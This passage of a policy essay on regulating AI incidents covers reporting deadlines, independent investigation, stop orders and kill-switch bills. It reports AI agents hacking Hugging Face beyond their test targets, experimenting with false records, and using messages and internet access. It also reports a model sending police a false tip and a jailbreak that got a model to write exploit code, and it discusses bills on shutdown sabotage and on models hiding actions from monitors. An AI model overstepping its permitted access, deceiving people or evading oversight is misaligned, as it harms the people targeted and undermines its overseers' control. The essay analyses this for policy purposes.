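The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds deadlines for a first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm.

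The proposed *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. Congress on 25 June, would give developers seven days to report attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, theft of model weights, and dangerous abilities in hacking, weapons or AI research. They would also have to report near misses in which luck rather than their own safeguards prevented serious harm. Fines could reach $2 million for each day of a violation.

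*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the shortest deadline, 24 hours. Before release, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not endanger the country. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident.

The table below applies each deadline to the Hugging Face breach, assuming the events were reportable. One column counts from 27 June, when staff looked into the alert, and the other from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models with the break-in, which had begun on 11 July.

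| Rule | Time allowed | Due date, counting from 27 June | Due date, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's proposal | 24 hours | 28 June | 21 July |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 2 July | 25 July |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | 4 July | 27 July |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so it could have met every deadline that started on 20 July. If the deadlines had started on 27 June, all except California's would have fallen before the break-in. The length of the deadline therefore matters less than the event that starts the clock. None of these rules would have helped if staff could look at the evidence, decide it was unimportant and report nothing.

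It is also doubtful that most of the rules applied. Nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic, so the incident could only fit SB 53's category for deception. The agents' experiments with false records are some evidence of deception, but Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. SB 53 also requires that such deception show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued either that the law covered the incident or that it didn't.

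The RAISE Act was not yet in force. In Europe, the duty to report already applied, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The model mainly responsible had never been on the market, so the duty may not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to it. Ortega's plan covers models only after public release, so an internal prototype would have had no national security case that the event could weaken.

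The AI Incident Reporting Act fits most closely, since the agents evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised access. But it excludes behaviour that arises only in a test designed to elicit that behaviour, if the model is not in public use and would not behave similarly if it were. A developer could argue that ExploitGym was such a test. The better reading is that OpenAI designed it to elicit attacks on practice targets, not on a real company. The exclusion would not cover the messages and internet access in May, because those occurred during training.

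According to Hoefer, the October guidance avoids these difficulties by defining a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's controls, even if no outsider is harmed. Congress could make reporting such incidents a legal duty. It would also need to decide when a developer should have known about an incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic did not detect it until late September, and it told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives developers no reason to look harder for incidents, so a law should also require monitoring good enough to detect them promptly.

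These rules all send reports to public authorities, and none sets a deadline for warning the victim. Hugging Face had already found and disclosed its breach by the time OpenAI called, but a smaller company might not have noticed.

### Who should investigate

A developer can start investigating at once and knows its own systems. With outside help, including from the security firm CrowdStrike, OpenAI published a detailed 37-page account in five weeks. But that account focused on technical lessons and left the handling of early warnings to a separate, continuing review. OpenAI had also retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, which companies often do to keep a consultant's findings out of court. This does not always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over such a report on a data breach.

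The victim also has records. Hugging Face published a post-mortem in July, and an employee who worked on it told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A victim's logs are valuable because the attacker's owner does not control them, but the logs cannot show why the models acted as they did.

METR and Redwood served as outside evaluators. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, read about 1,300 transcripts with the help of AI, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They accepted no fee, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing. They got much better data on the second and third visits, and corrected and expanded their report as a result.

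OpenAI still chose the dates and could remove non-public information, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR's agreement formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts came from those July days. The warnings in May, the safeguards and OpenAI's response were out of scope. The evaluators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis. It was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR considered the model's judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

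METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this concern had affected how it drafted and edited the report, although it stood by its conclusions. Any investigator who depends on an invitation will feel the same pressure. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence".

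Neither report explains why people at OpenAI let the tests continue after seeing the warnings. This omission is serious, given that the Kemeny Commission traced the Three Mile Island accident mainly to people and organisations. The question is more pressing because the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns months earlier.

Senators took up the breach in September 2026 with letters and a hearing. Letters are quick to send, but a company can answer them selectively. A hearing obliges executives to answer in public, and a committee can follow up with subpoenas, which compel witnesses to appear and produce documents. But a committee rarely has staff who could analyse a thousand transcripts, and each member has only a few minutes for questions. Hearings are better for establishing who knew about a warning than why a model behaved as it did.

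The class action against OpenAI could examine the company's conduct more closely, because plaintiffs can demand internal messages and question employees under oath. If the case survives early motions to dismiss, this process may take years. The parties may also settle and keep the documents private. The court's task is to decide whether OpenAI owes anyone money, and the answer may not depend on the technical cause.

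The US National Transportation Safety Board is the usual model for a standing investigator. It employs its own specialists, can issue subpoenas and takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders after a crash. Manufacturers and airlines join its investigations because they understand the equipment, but the board excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. It usually publishes a preliminary report of the basic facts within about a month and a final report a year or more later. An AI investigator could adopt the same two stages. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also favours narrower early inquiries to establish basic facts, followed by deeper ones.

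The United States has already tried a standing board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. The board had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked in the industry. The department dismissed the members in January 2025, in the middle of an inquiry. An AI board would need a basis in statute to avoid being dismissed in the same way.

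A board of this kind seems best for the most serious incidents. For the first weeks, outside evaluators under contract are a workable substitute if a regulator, rather than the developer, sets their questions and approves any redactions.

### Subpoenas, immunity and blame

Investigators most need the power to compel evidence when a developer has something to hide. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Secretary of Commerce subpoena witnesses and documents, but only to enforce the reporting duty. The Secretary could find out whether a developer had reported an incident properly, but might have no power to establish its cause. Ortega would give an agency broader authority to examine the model and the developer's records, and to require improvements from every relevant developer.

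People who are compelled to give information may still not be candid. Engineers who fear a lawsuit or losing their jobs will write less down and answer questions narrowly. A frank report may also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when, as Hoefer notes. Aviation deals with this by investigating causes separately from blame. The NTSB's conclusions are inadmissible in suits for damages, although litigants can use much of the underlying factual evidence. For events other than accidents and crimes, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

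The AI Incident Reporting Act would go further. Nobody could use a developer's report in a civil, criminal or administrative case against that developer, and no government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The bill makes exceptions for responding to a public safety risk and for enforcing the reporting duty. Plaintiffs could still sue on evidence they obtained independently.

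Protecting reports from use in lawsuits is reasonable, since developers might otherwise disclose very little in them. The ban on using them to regulate is harder to defend. A regulator could probably suspend a dangerous model under the public-safety exception, but the developer could dispute in court whether the danger was still present. A later rule based on several reports might face the same challenge. Congress could keep the protection against damages and penalties while explicitly allowing a regulator to use reports to set conditions, write rules or withdraw approval.

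Immunity for individual witnesses needs more care. In 1987 Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide, immunity for his testimony about secret arms sales to Iran. An appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because the testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. A committee that wants an engineer's account of an AI incident should consult prosecutors before granting immunity.

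Aviation also separates the investigator from the rule-maker. The NTSB recommends changes and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to require them, so the NTSB is free to find that a rule was at fault. Ortega's agency would do both jobs. Rogovin severely criticised the NRC while working for it, so the separation is not essential, but it is safer than depending on an investigator's courage.

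### Choosing what to investigate

No one can thoroughly investigate every incident. OpenAI's review after the breach covered millions of recorded runs, and a monitoring system that flagged only one in a thousand would still flag thousands. Thorough inquiries are also expensive. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. If each inquiry used $400,000 in computing, as METR's did, 50 would cost $20 million before salaries. A government could afford that, but a thousand would cost $400 million.

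When ranking events, an investigator should ask what would have happened if one more safeguard had failed or the model had been more capable. An event that nearly exposed a hospital's records would then rank above one that deleted a developer's test files. Ranking events by the harm they did would have put both Davis-Besse and the June alert near the bottom of the list. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, health care and industry record near misses as well as accidents, and use them to review single cases and to find patterns.

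Repeated events deserve attention even if each is minor. European rules on digital resilience require banks to combine incidents that share a root cause when deciding whether they must report them. Under a similar rule, the agents' notes in May, the June alert and the July outage would have counted as one worsening problem. Some harms, such as the effect of chatbots on users at risk of psychosis or suicide, have no distinct event. For those, Gomez and colleagues suggest investigating when the rate of harm rises abnormally above a baseline. Developers would first have to agree on how to measure that rate.

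The regulator also needs a way to check events that developers have classified as minor, because the June alert was one of them. It could select some at random and have outsiders reassess them. If a developer had misclassified 5% of its minor events, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the mistakes (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A sample with no mistakes would be good evidence that misclassification was uncommon, though not proof that it never happened.

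## Deciding whether to stop releases or withdraw a model

A regulator may have to decide whether to stop an AI system weeks or months before investigators know why it failed. In the meantime, the faulty model and others with the same fault could continue to do damage. But a stop harms developers and users every day it lasts, and investigators may eventually find that it was unnecessary.

### The parts of a stop order

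A stop order can cover one model, everything one developer makes, or the whole industry. A narrow order is cheaper and easier to defend in court, but it leaves the public exposed if other developers' models have the same fault. An order against a whole company makes sense when the regulator no longer trusts its management, as was the case with the NRC and the owner of Three Mile Island.

The regulator also has to specify whether the order stops training, testing, release or use. A ban on release or use would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, so a regulator worried about loss of control may need to stop testing or training. Compliance is harder to verify in those cases because the work happens on the developer's own computers.

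Officials then have to decide how the stop ends. In 1979, Bickwit saw drawbacks in both fixed end dates and restart criteria. A reasonable compromise is a short stop, perhaps two weeks, that the regulator can renew only if it publishes its reasons and the repairs it wants.

The legal basis limits all these choices. An official who uses a power written for another field has to work within that field's categories, even if those categories fit the danger badly.

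### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not ground the 737 MAX. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the nose kept dropping, without mentioning MCAS by name.

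The FAA completed a risk analysis on 3 December. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, the analysis predicted as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody corrected the flaw. The agency let the MAX keep flying, relying on its instructions to pilots until Boeing could revise the software.

The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes over the MAX fleet's lifetime implied a small near-term risk, even though the total sounds like a decisive reason to ground the aircraft. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, the estimate equals about one crash per 3.5 million aircraft-days. Roughly 350 MAX jets were in service that winter, so the chance of a crash on any given day was about 1 in 10,000, and the chance of one before 10 March was about 1%. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people.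 The FAA may have been very unlucky, but its estimate was more likely far too low.

China grounded the MAX the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents. The FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) records that the agency used its power to act immediately when its head finds "that an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce". The order covered only the two MAX versions then in service, so other Boeing aircraft kept flying.

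The grounding lasted 20 months. After the order ended, airlines still had to make the repairs in a new airworthiness directive, do maintenance on the stored aircraft and retrain pilots before resuming flights, according to FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020). The repairs included software that compared two sensors. FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020) explains that the agency also kept the job of certifying each newly built MAX, having previously let Boeing do much of this work. In September 2020 the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) had blamed the crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

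The grounding lasted twenty months, far longer than expected in March 2019, but airlines and the public could check the conditions for return. Foreign regulators also reviewed the repairs, which mattered because airlines would have had limited use for an aircraft that only U.S. regulators trusted. The serious mistake came earlier, when the FAA relied on a very uncertain estimate to let the aircraft keep flying.

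### The deepwater drilling moratorium

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium on new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. The moratorium stopped work at 33 exploratory wells and froze new permits, but it allowed shallow-water drilling and production from existing oil wells to continue.

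Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the rigs, sued along with other companies. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck v. Salazar*. He accepted that the department could suspend drilling to prevent serious harm, but found that it had not explained why the failure of one rig justified stopping all of them, or why it had set the limit at 500 feet. The department's safety report also wrongly implied that a panel of outside engineers had endorsed the six-month stop. Several of the engineers objected publicly, and the department's inspector general later traced the error to late edits at the White House.

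An appeals court refused to put Feldman's ruling on hold. On 12 July Salazar replaced the first order with a second, which had a much longer explanation and was to run until 30 November. The new order dropped the depth limit and applied to rigs with certain kinds of blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency. In practice it covered nearly the same wells. Salazar justified the length of the stop by saying that the department needed time to write safety rules, and that the industry had to show it could contain a deep-sea leak and had equipment to spare for another spill.

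Salazar ended the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, once new safety rules were ready. Companies had to meet those rules and prove that they could cap a runaway well before they could resume drilling. The department approved the first of the halted deepwater wells on 28 February 2011, more than four months after the moratorium ended. Feldman held the department in contempt that month for evading his injunction, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because the injunction had not forbidden a new order. A government study in September 2010 estimated temporary job losses from the moratorium at 8,000 to 12,000.

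Congress did little. In July 2010 the House passed a bill that would have tightened drilling law and removed the $75 million limit on an oil company's liability for damages, but the Senate never voted on it. The main law Congress passed, in 2012, sent most of the civil penalties from the spill to the Gulf states. The department issued the new safety rules under powers it already had.

An AI regulator could easily repeat the first order's mistake by pausing every model above a training-compute threshold after an incident. Such a threshold is as rough a guide to danger as the 500-foot limit, and a court would want to know why a model just below it was safe. Salazar's second order specified the equipment that had failed. An equivalent AI order would specify the ability or training method involved.

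### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that find and fix software flaws, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It sold Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

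Researchers at Amazon found a way around those safeguards, known as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with officials. The government then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models for all users. Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. President Trump approved export controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the company could not keep the model available under them, and Lutnick reportedly answered that this was the point.

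The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received evidence only verbally.

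Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Export rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule was designed for cases such as an engineer handing over blueprints or source code. To apply it to ordinary users of Fable 5, Commerce had to treat an answer to a typed question as a release of the model itself.

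Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that reading a considerable stretch. Users never see the model's parameters or source code, and Commerce had classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers, but the deemed-export rule excludes machine-readable software even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. The letter also barred citizens of every country, although one rule it cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia.

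Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face. The theory was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees, who might handle the model's parameters, so the order risked locking out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. He was more doubtful about remote access. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

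Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so some of the disruption to users continued after the stop ended. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

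David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the order as a last resort. In the account Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused to repair the model or withdraw it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps in a few weeks. That would be a respectable reason for a brief stop, since a few weeks' warning could help people repairing power grids and payment systems.

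Anthropic responded mainly by reporting that every other model it tested, including a Chinese one and some of its own much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. If so, the stop removed almost no danger. Security experts led by Alex Stamos, formerly Meta's chief security officer, argued that the stop hurt defenders more than attackers. Transformer's article accepted that some form of licensing might be necessary, but objected that this order followed no formal test or agreed threshold and questioned the government's motives. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. The Brennan Center notes that one federal judge found this designation unconstitutional. An appeals court later upheld a parallel designation.

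The decision also caused problems abroad. President Macron of France said it was good that the United States recognised the danger, but called the decision "strictly nationalist" in some respects. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, concluded that foreign doubts about American suppliers were justified.

On the public evidence, the critics have the better case. The government may have had secret information that justified the stop, and a stop of a few days to examine Amazon's report would have been easy to defend. But Commerce's own testers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reportedly examined Fable 5 before release, and nobody had told Anthropic to hold it back. The purpose of the stop was also unclear. It could have been meant to last until the government's defences were stronger or until Anthropic's classifier was better, and other developers had no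 published standard to show them which condition applied.

### The gated release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still off the market, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations received the model.

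CAISI tested it over the following two weeks, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had given the "green light" for a general launch two days later. A White House official denied that any such permission existed, saying release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI had said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default", according to the German broadcaster DW.

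The second stop was less disruptive than the first, because holding back a new model for two weeks affects far fewer people than withdrawing one they already use, and selected customers could work with GPT-5.6 in the meantime. But OpenAI had no order to challenge and no standard to meet. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it. An informal request is quick and flexible, but the developer cannot appeal it, and the public cannot find out whether the testing turned up anything.

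### When a stop pays for itself

A regulator can apply the cost test for overreaction to each day of a stop. Let *q* be the chance of another incident that day without the stop, *L* the loss it would cause, *f* the share of the danger that the stop removes, and *C* the daily cost of stopping. The stop prevents more expected loss than it costs when *q* × *f* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the break-even value of *q* is *C* ÷ (*f* × *L*).

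Suppose withdrawing one model costs its developer and users $20 million a day, while pausing every developer's releases costs $200 million a day. The table gives the daily chance of another incident at which each measure would prevent enough expected harm to equal its cost, assuming the measure removes all the danger.

| Loss from another incident | One model withdrawn | All releases paused |
|---|---|---|
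| $1 billion | 2% | 20% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| $100 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% |

A daily chance of 0.2% amounts to about a 52% chance of at least one incident over a year. To justify withdrawing a model indefinitely over a possible $10 billion loss, a regulator would have to think another incident more likely than not within a year. For a possible $100 billion loss, a yearly chance of about 7% would be enough.

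These thresholds rise if a stop is only partly effective. If three-quarters of the would-be attackers can switch to another model, *f* is 0.25 and every figure in the table quadruples. Much of the argument over Fable 5 was about *f*. Anthropic's tests imply that it was close to zero for the exploit in Amazon's report. If so, no plausible loss would justify the order. Sacks' account implies that Fable 5 offered attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

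The MAX shows how much the decision can depend on *q*. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion, which works out to about $30 million for each day the MAX was grounded. The second crash killed 157 people and also caused the grounding. If each life is valued at roughly $10 million, close to the figure American transport officials then used, a fair estimate of the total loss is about $20 billion. The break-even chance of another crash was therefore about 0.15% a day. The FAA's analysis implied a chance of 0.01%, low enough to justify flying. But the MAX had crashed once in about 17 months of service, which suggests 0.19%, high enough to justify a grounding. One crash is weak evidence, the instructions to pilots should have reduced the risk, and nobody at the FAA could have foreseen Boeing's costs. Still, an official who compared the two estimates in December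 2018 would have had good reason to doubt the lower one.

A short stop has a further benefit if it gives investigators time to find out which estimate is right. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an incident came from a serious fault, with a 1% chance each day of causing a $10 billion loss, and a 70% chance that it was an isolated event. Withdrawing the model costs $20 million a day, a permanent repair will take 100 days, and a week's investigation will show whether the fault exists. After the week, the regulator keeps the model off the market only if the fault is real.

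| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the model running for 100 days | $3 billion |
| Withdraw it for 100 days | $2 billion |
| Investigate for a week with the model running | $768 million |
| Withdraw it for a week and investigate | $698 million |

Most of the saving comes from the investigation. Withdrawing the model during that week saves another $70 million, because the expected harm of $30 million a day exceeds the stop's cost of $20 million a day. If the chance of a serious fault were only 10%, it would be cheaper to investigate with the model running, at $256 million compared with $326 million if it were withdrawn. A regulator that orders a short stop should therefore know what it hopes to learn. If investigators have learned nothing after a week, the case for a second week is weaker unless they can name a test they have yet to run.

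All these calculations measure losses in money and assume that society can recover from them. Where an incident might kill thousands of people, or release a model that nobody can shut down, a regulator could reasonably act at a lower probability than the formula gives. Delay also does harm that the formula can miss, for example to a hospital whose security staff were using the model to repair its network.

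### Two proposals for a power to stop models

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order anything from suspending particular accounts to shutting down the model, in proportion to the incident.

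A covered incident would be any of the following, outside structured testing:

- a model sabotages an instruction to shut it down;
- a model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The developer would have to obey the order at once, preserve the model's parameters and records, and tell users. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The developer could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Fines for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. A company that earned more than $20 million a day from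 the model might profit from defying the order, but the government could also ask a court to enforce it.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face breach and the "awkward" use of export law in June. The bill doesn't fit either case very well. A jailbreak that reveals a few software flaws is misuse, and would not be a covered incident unless the model also did something its developer or operator had not intended. The Hugging Face breach looks more like a covered incident, but the bill excludes structured testing and technology that a company keeps to itself, which would give OpenAI much the same defences it has under the reporting rules.

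TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a shutdown could also cut businesses off from a service they depend on, though the bill tells officials to consider moving critical operations to a backup or an older model. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, doubts that a switch would solve the problem of unpredictable agents. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the bill would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. A central shutdown control would be an attractive target for hackers, but developers that run models on their own servers can already switch them off.

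I would not weigh those objections as heavily as an omission in the text: the bill has no restart criteria.

An order would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside, and the developer would have no list of repairs to work through. CISA may also have too few people to judge whether a repair has worked. The Brennan Center reported in June that the Trump administration had cut the agency's staff by a third.

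Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give the decision to a judge. The draft concerns catastrophic risk, with thresholds of $1 billion in damage or 50 people harmed. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case against the model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

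Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. In the break-even formula, the judge would have to count *C* but could ignore *L*. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

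Anthropic lost two models on a Friday evening and understandably wants a judge involved. In its June statement, it had also supported a government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process. But its draft would be slow in an emergency unless a judge could grant a temporary order within hours, and its high thresholds suit disasters better than warnings. The two bills could be combined so that the agency could order a stop for a few days on its own authority but would need a judge's approval to extend it. The judge would weigh the harm on both sides.

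### Constitutional and administrative limits

An American agency can stop a model only if Congress has given it the power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that an approval system for AI models would need new legislation for this reason. An agency that stretched an old law to pause the whole industry would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge. An order against one model would be a smaller use of power, but it would still need a statute that covers the case.

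The Administrative Procedure Act adds a duty to give reasons. Courts can set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency has not connected the evidence with its decision, which is why Salazar initially lost in *Hornbeck*. This test largely doesn't apply to export controls, because Congress exempted them from that part of the Act. A company in Anthropic's position could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. The exemption helps explain why export law appeals to officials who want to act quickly, and why it is a poor basis for a permanent system.

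Free speech is the least settled limit. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required an export licence for his encryption program. A district court treated the source code as speech, but the case left no binding precedent, and later courts have considered how far software performs a function rather than expresses an idea. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its parameters. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's answers are poorly described as messages from one human to another. Another Lawfare essay warns that careless rules could fail under America's "stringent free speech protections".

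*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to settle the question. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, which requires the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft would come close to meeting that standard. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require the developer to go to court, and it sets no deadline for a ruling.

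The Constitution also guarantees due process, which normally means notice and a hearing before the government takes away something of value. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards if it comes soon. Mark and Scher consider due process a minor obstacle, but advise lawmakers to define when a developer acquires a right to release a model. Compensation is also unlikely to be a serious obstacle to a short pause. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment.

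An order against a single company could also be challenged as retaliation, because the government is not allowed to use its powers to punish a critic. Officials who stop one developer's model but leave equally capable rivals alone should be able to point to a technical difference between them. In June the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, according to Rozenshtein, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic. Even if the security concern was genuine, his remarks would have given Anthropic's lawyers useful evidence of retaliation.

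## Writing rules for a single dangerous capability

While a stop is in force, a regulator can write a rule for the ability that caused the incident. If criminals have used a model to break into hospital computer systems, the rule might restrict models that find and exploit software flaws, while people could keep using AI to write letters or translate documents. By contrast, the June withdrawal of Fable 5 made the model unavailable for every purpose.

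A narrow rule is also easier to explain to the public because it addresses the harm people saw. It is easier to defend in court than a sweeping order like the first drilling moratorium.

### From an incident to a rule

The regulator starts by naming the capability in terms specific enough to test, such as "finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and writing code that exploits it, without expert help." "Hacking" is too broad, because security staff do it legitimately every day.

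Which test to use depends on who is likely to do the harm. One kind measures what a model can do alone, such as how many of 100 flawed programs it can break into. Another measures how much the model helps a beginner. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Chinese institute examined 15 code-writing models in 2025 and was concerned about how often non-professionals could produce complete attack code with them. The institute rated two of the models high risk.

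Next, the regulator sets a threshold, such as 20 of the 100 programs, and decides what a developer must do when a model reaches it. The developer might have to limit access to the model to vetted security teams, guard its parameters more closely or keep records of its use. The rule also needs a review date and an official who can change the test sooner, since developers will learn what the test rewards.

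A test score is only a substitute for the danger the regulator cares about. The legal article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* accepts that such substitutes are often sensible. A speed limit of 55, for example, is easier to enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some fast driving is safe. But substitutes can fail badly when technology changes. In 1992 Congress passed a law to collect royalties on machines that made digital copies of music. Congress expected people to use digital tape, and the law's definition left out recordings on computer hard drives. When MP3 players appeared a few years later, an appeals court held that the law did not cover them.

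### The gain-of-function pause

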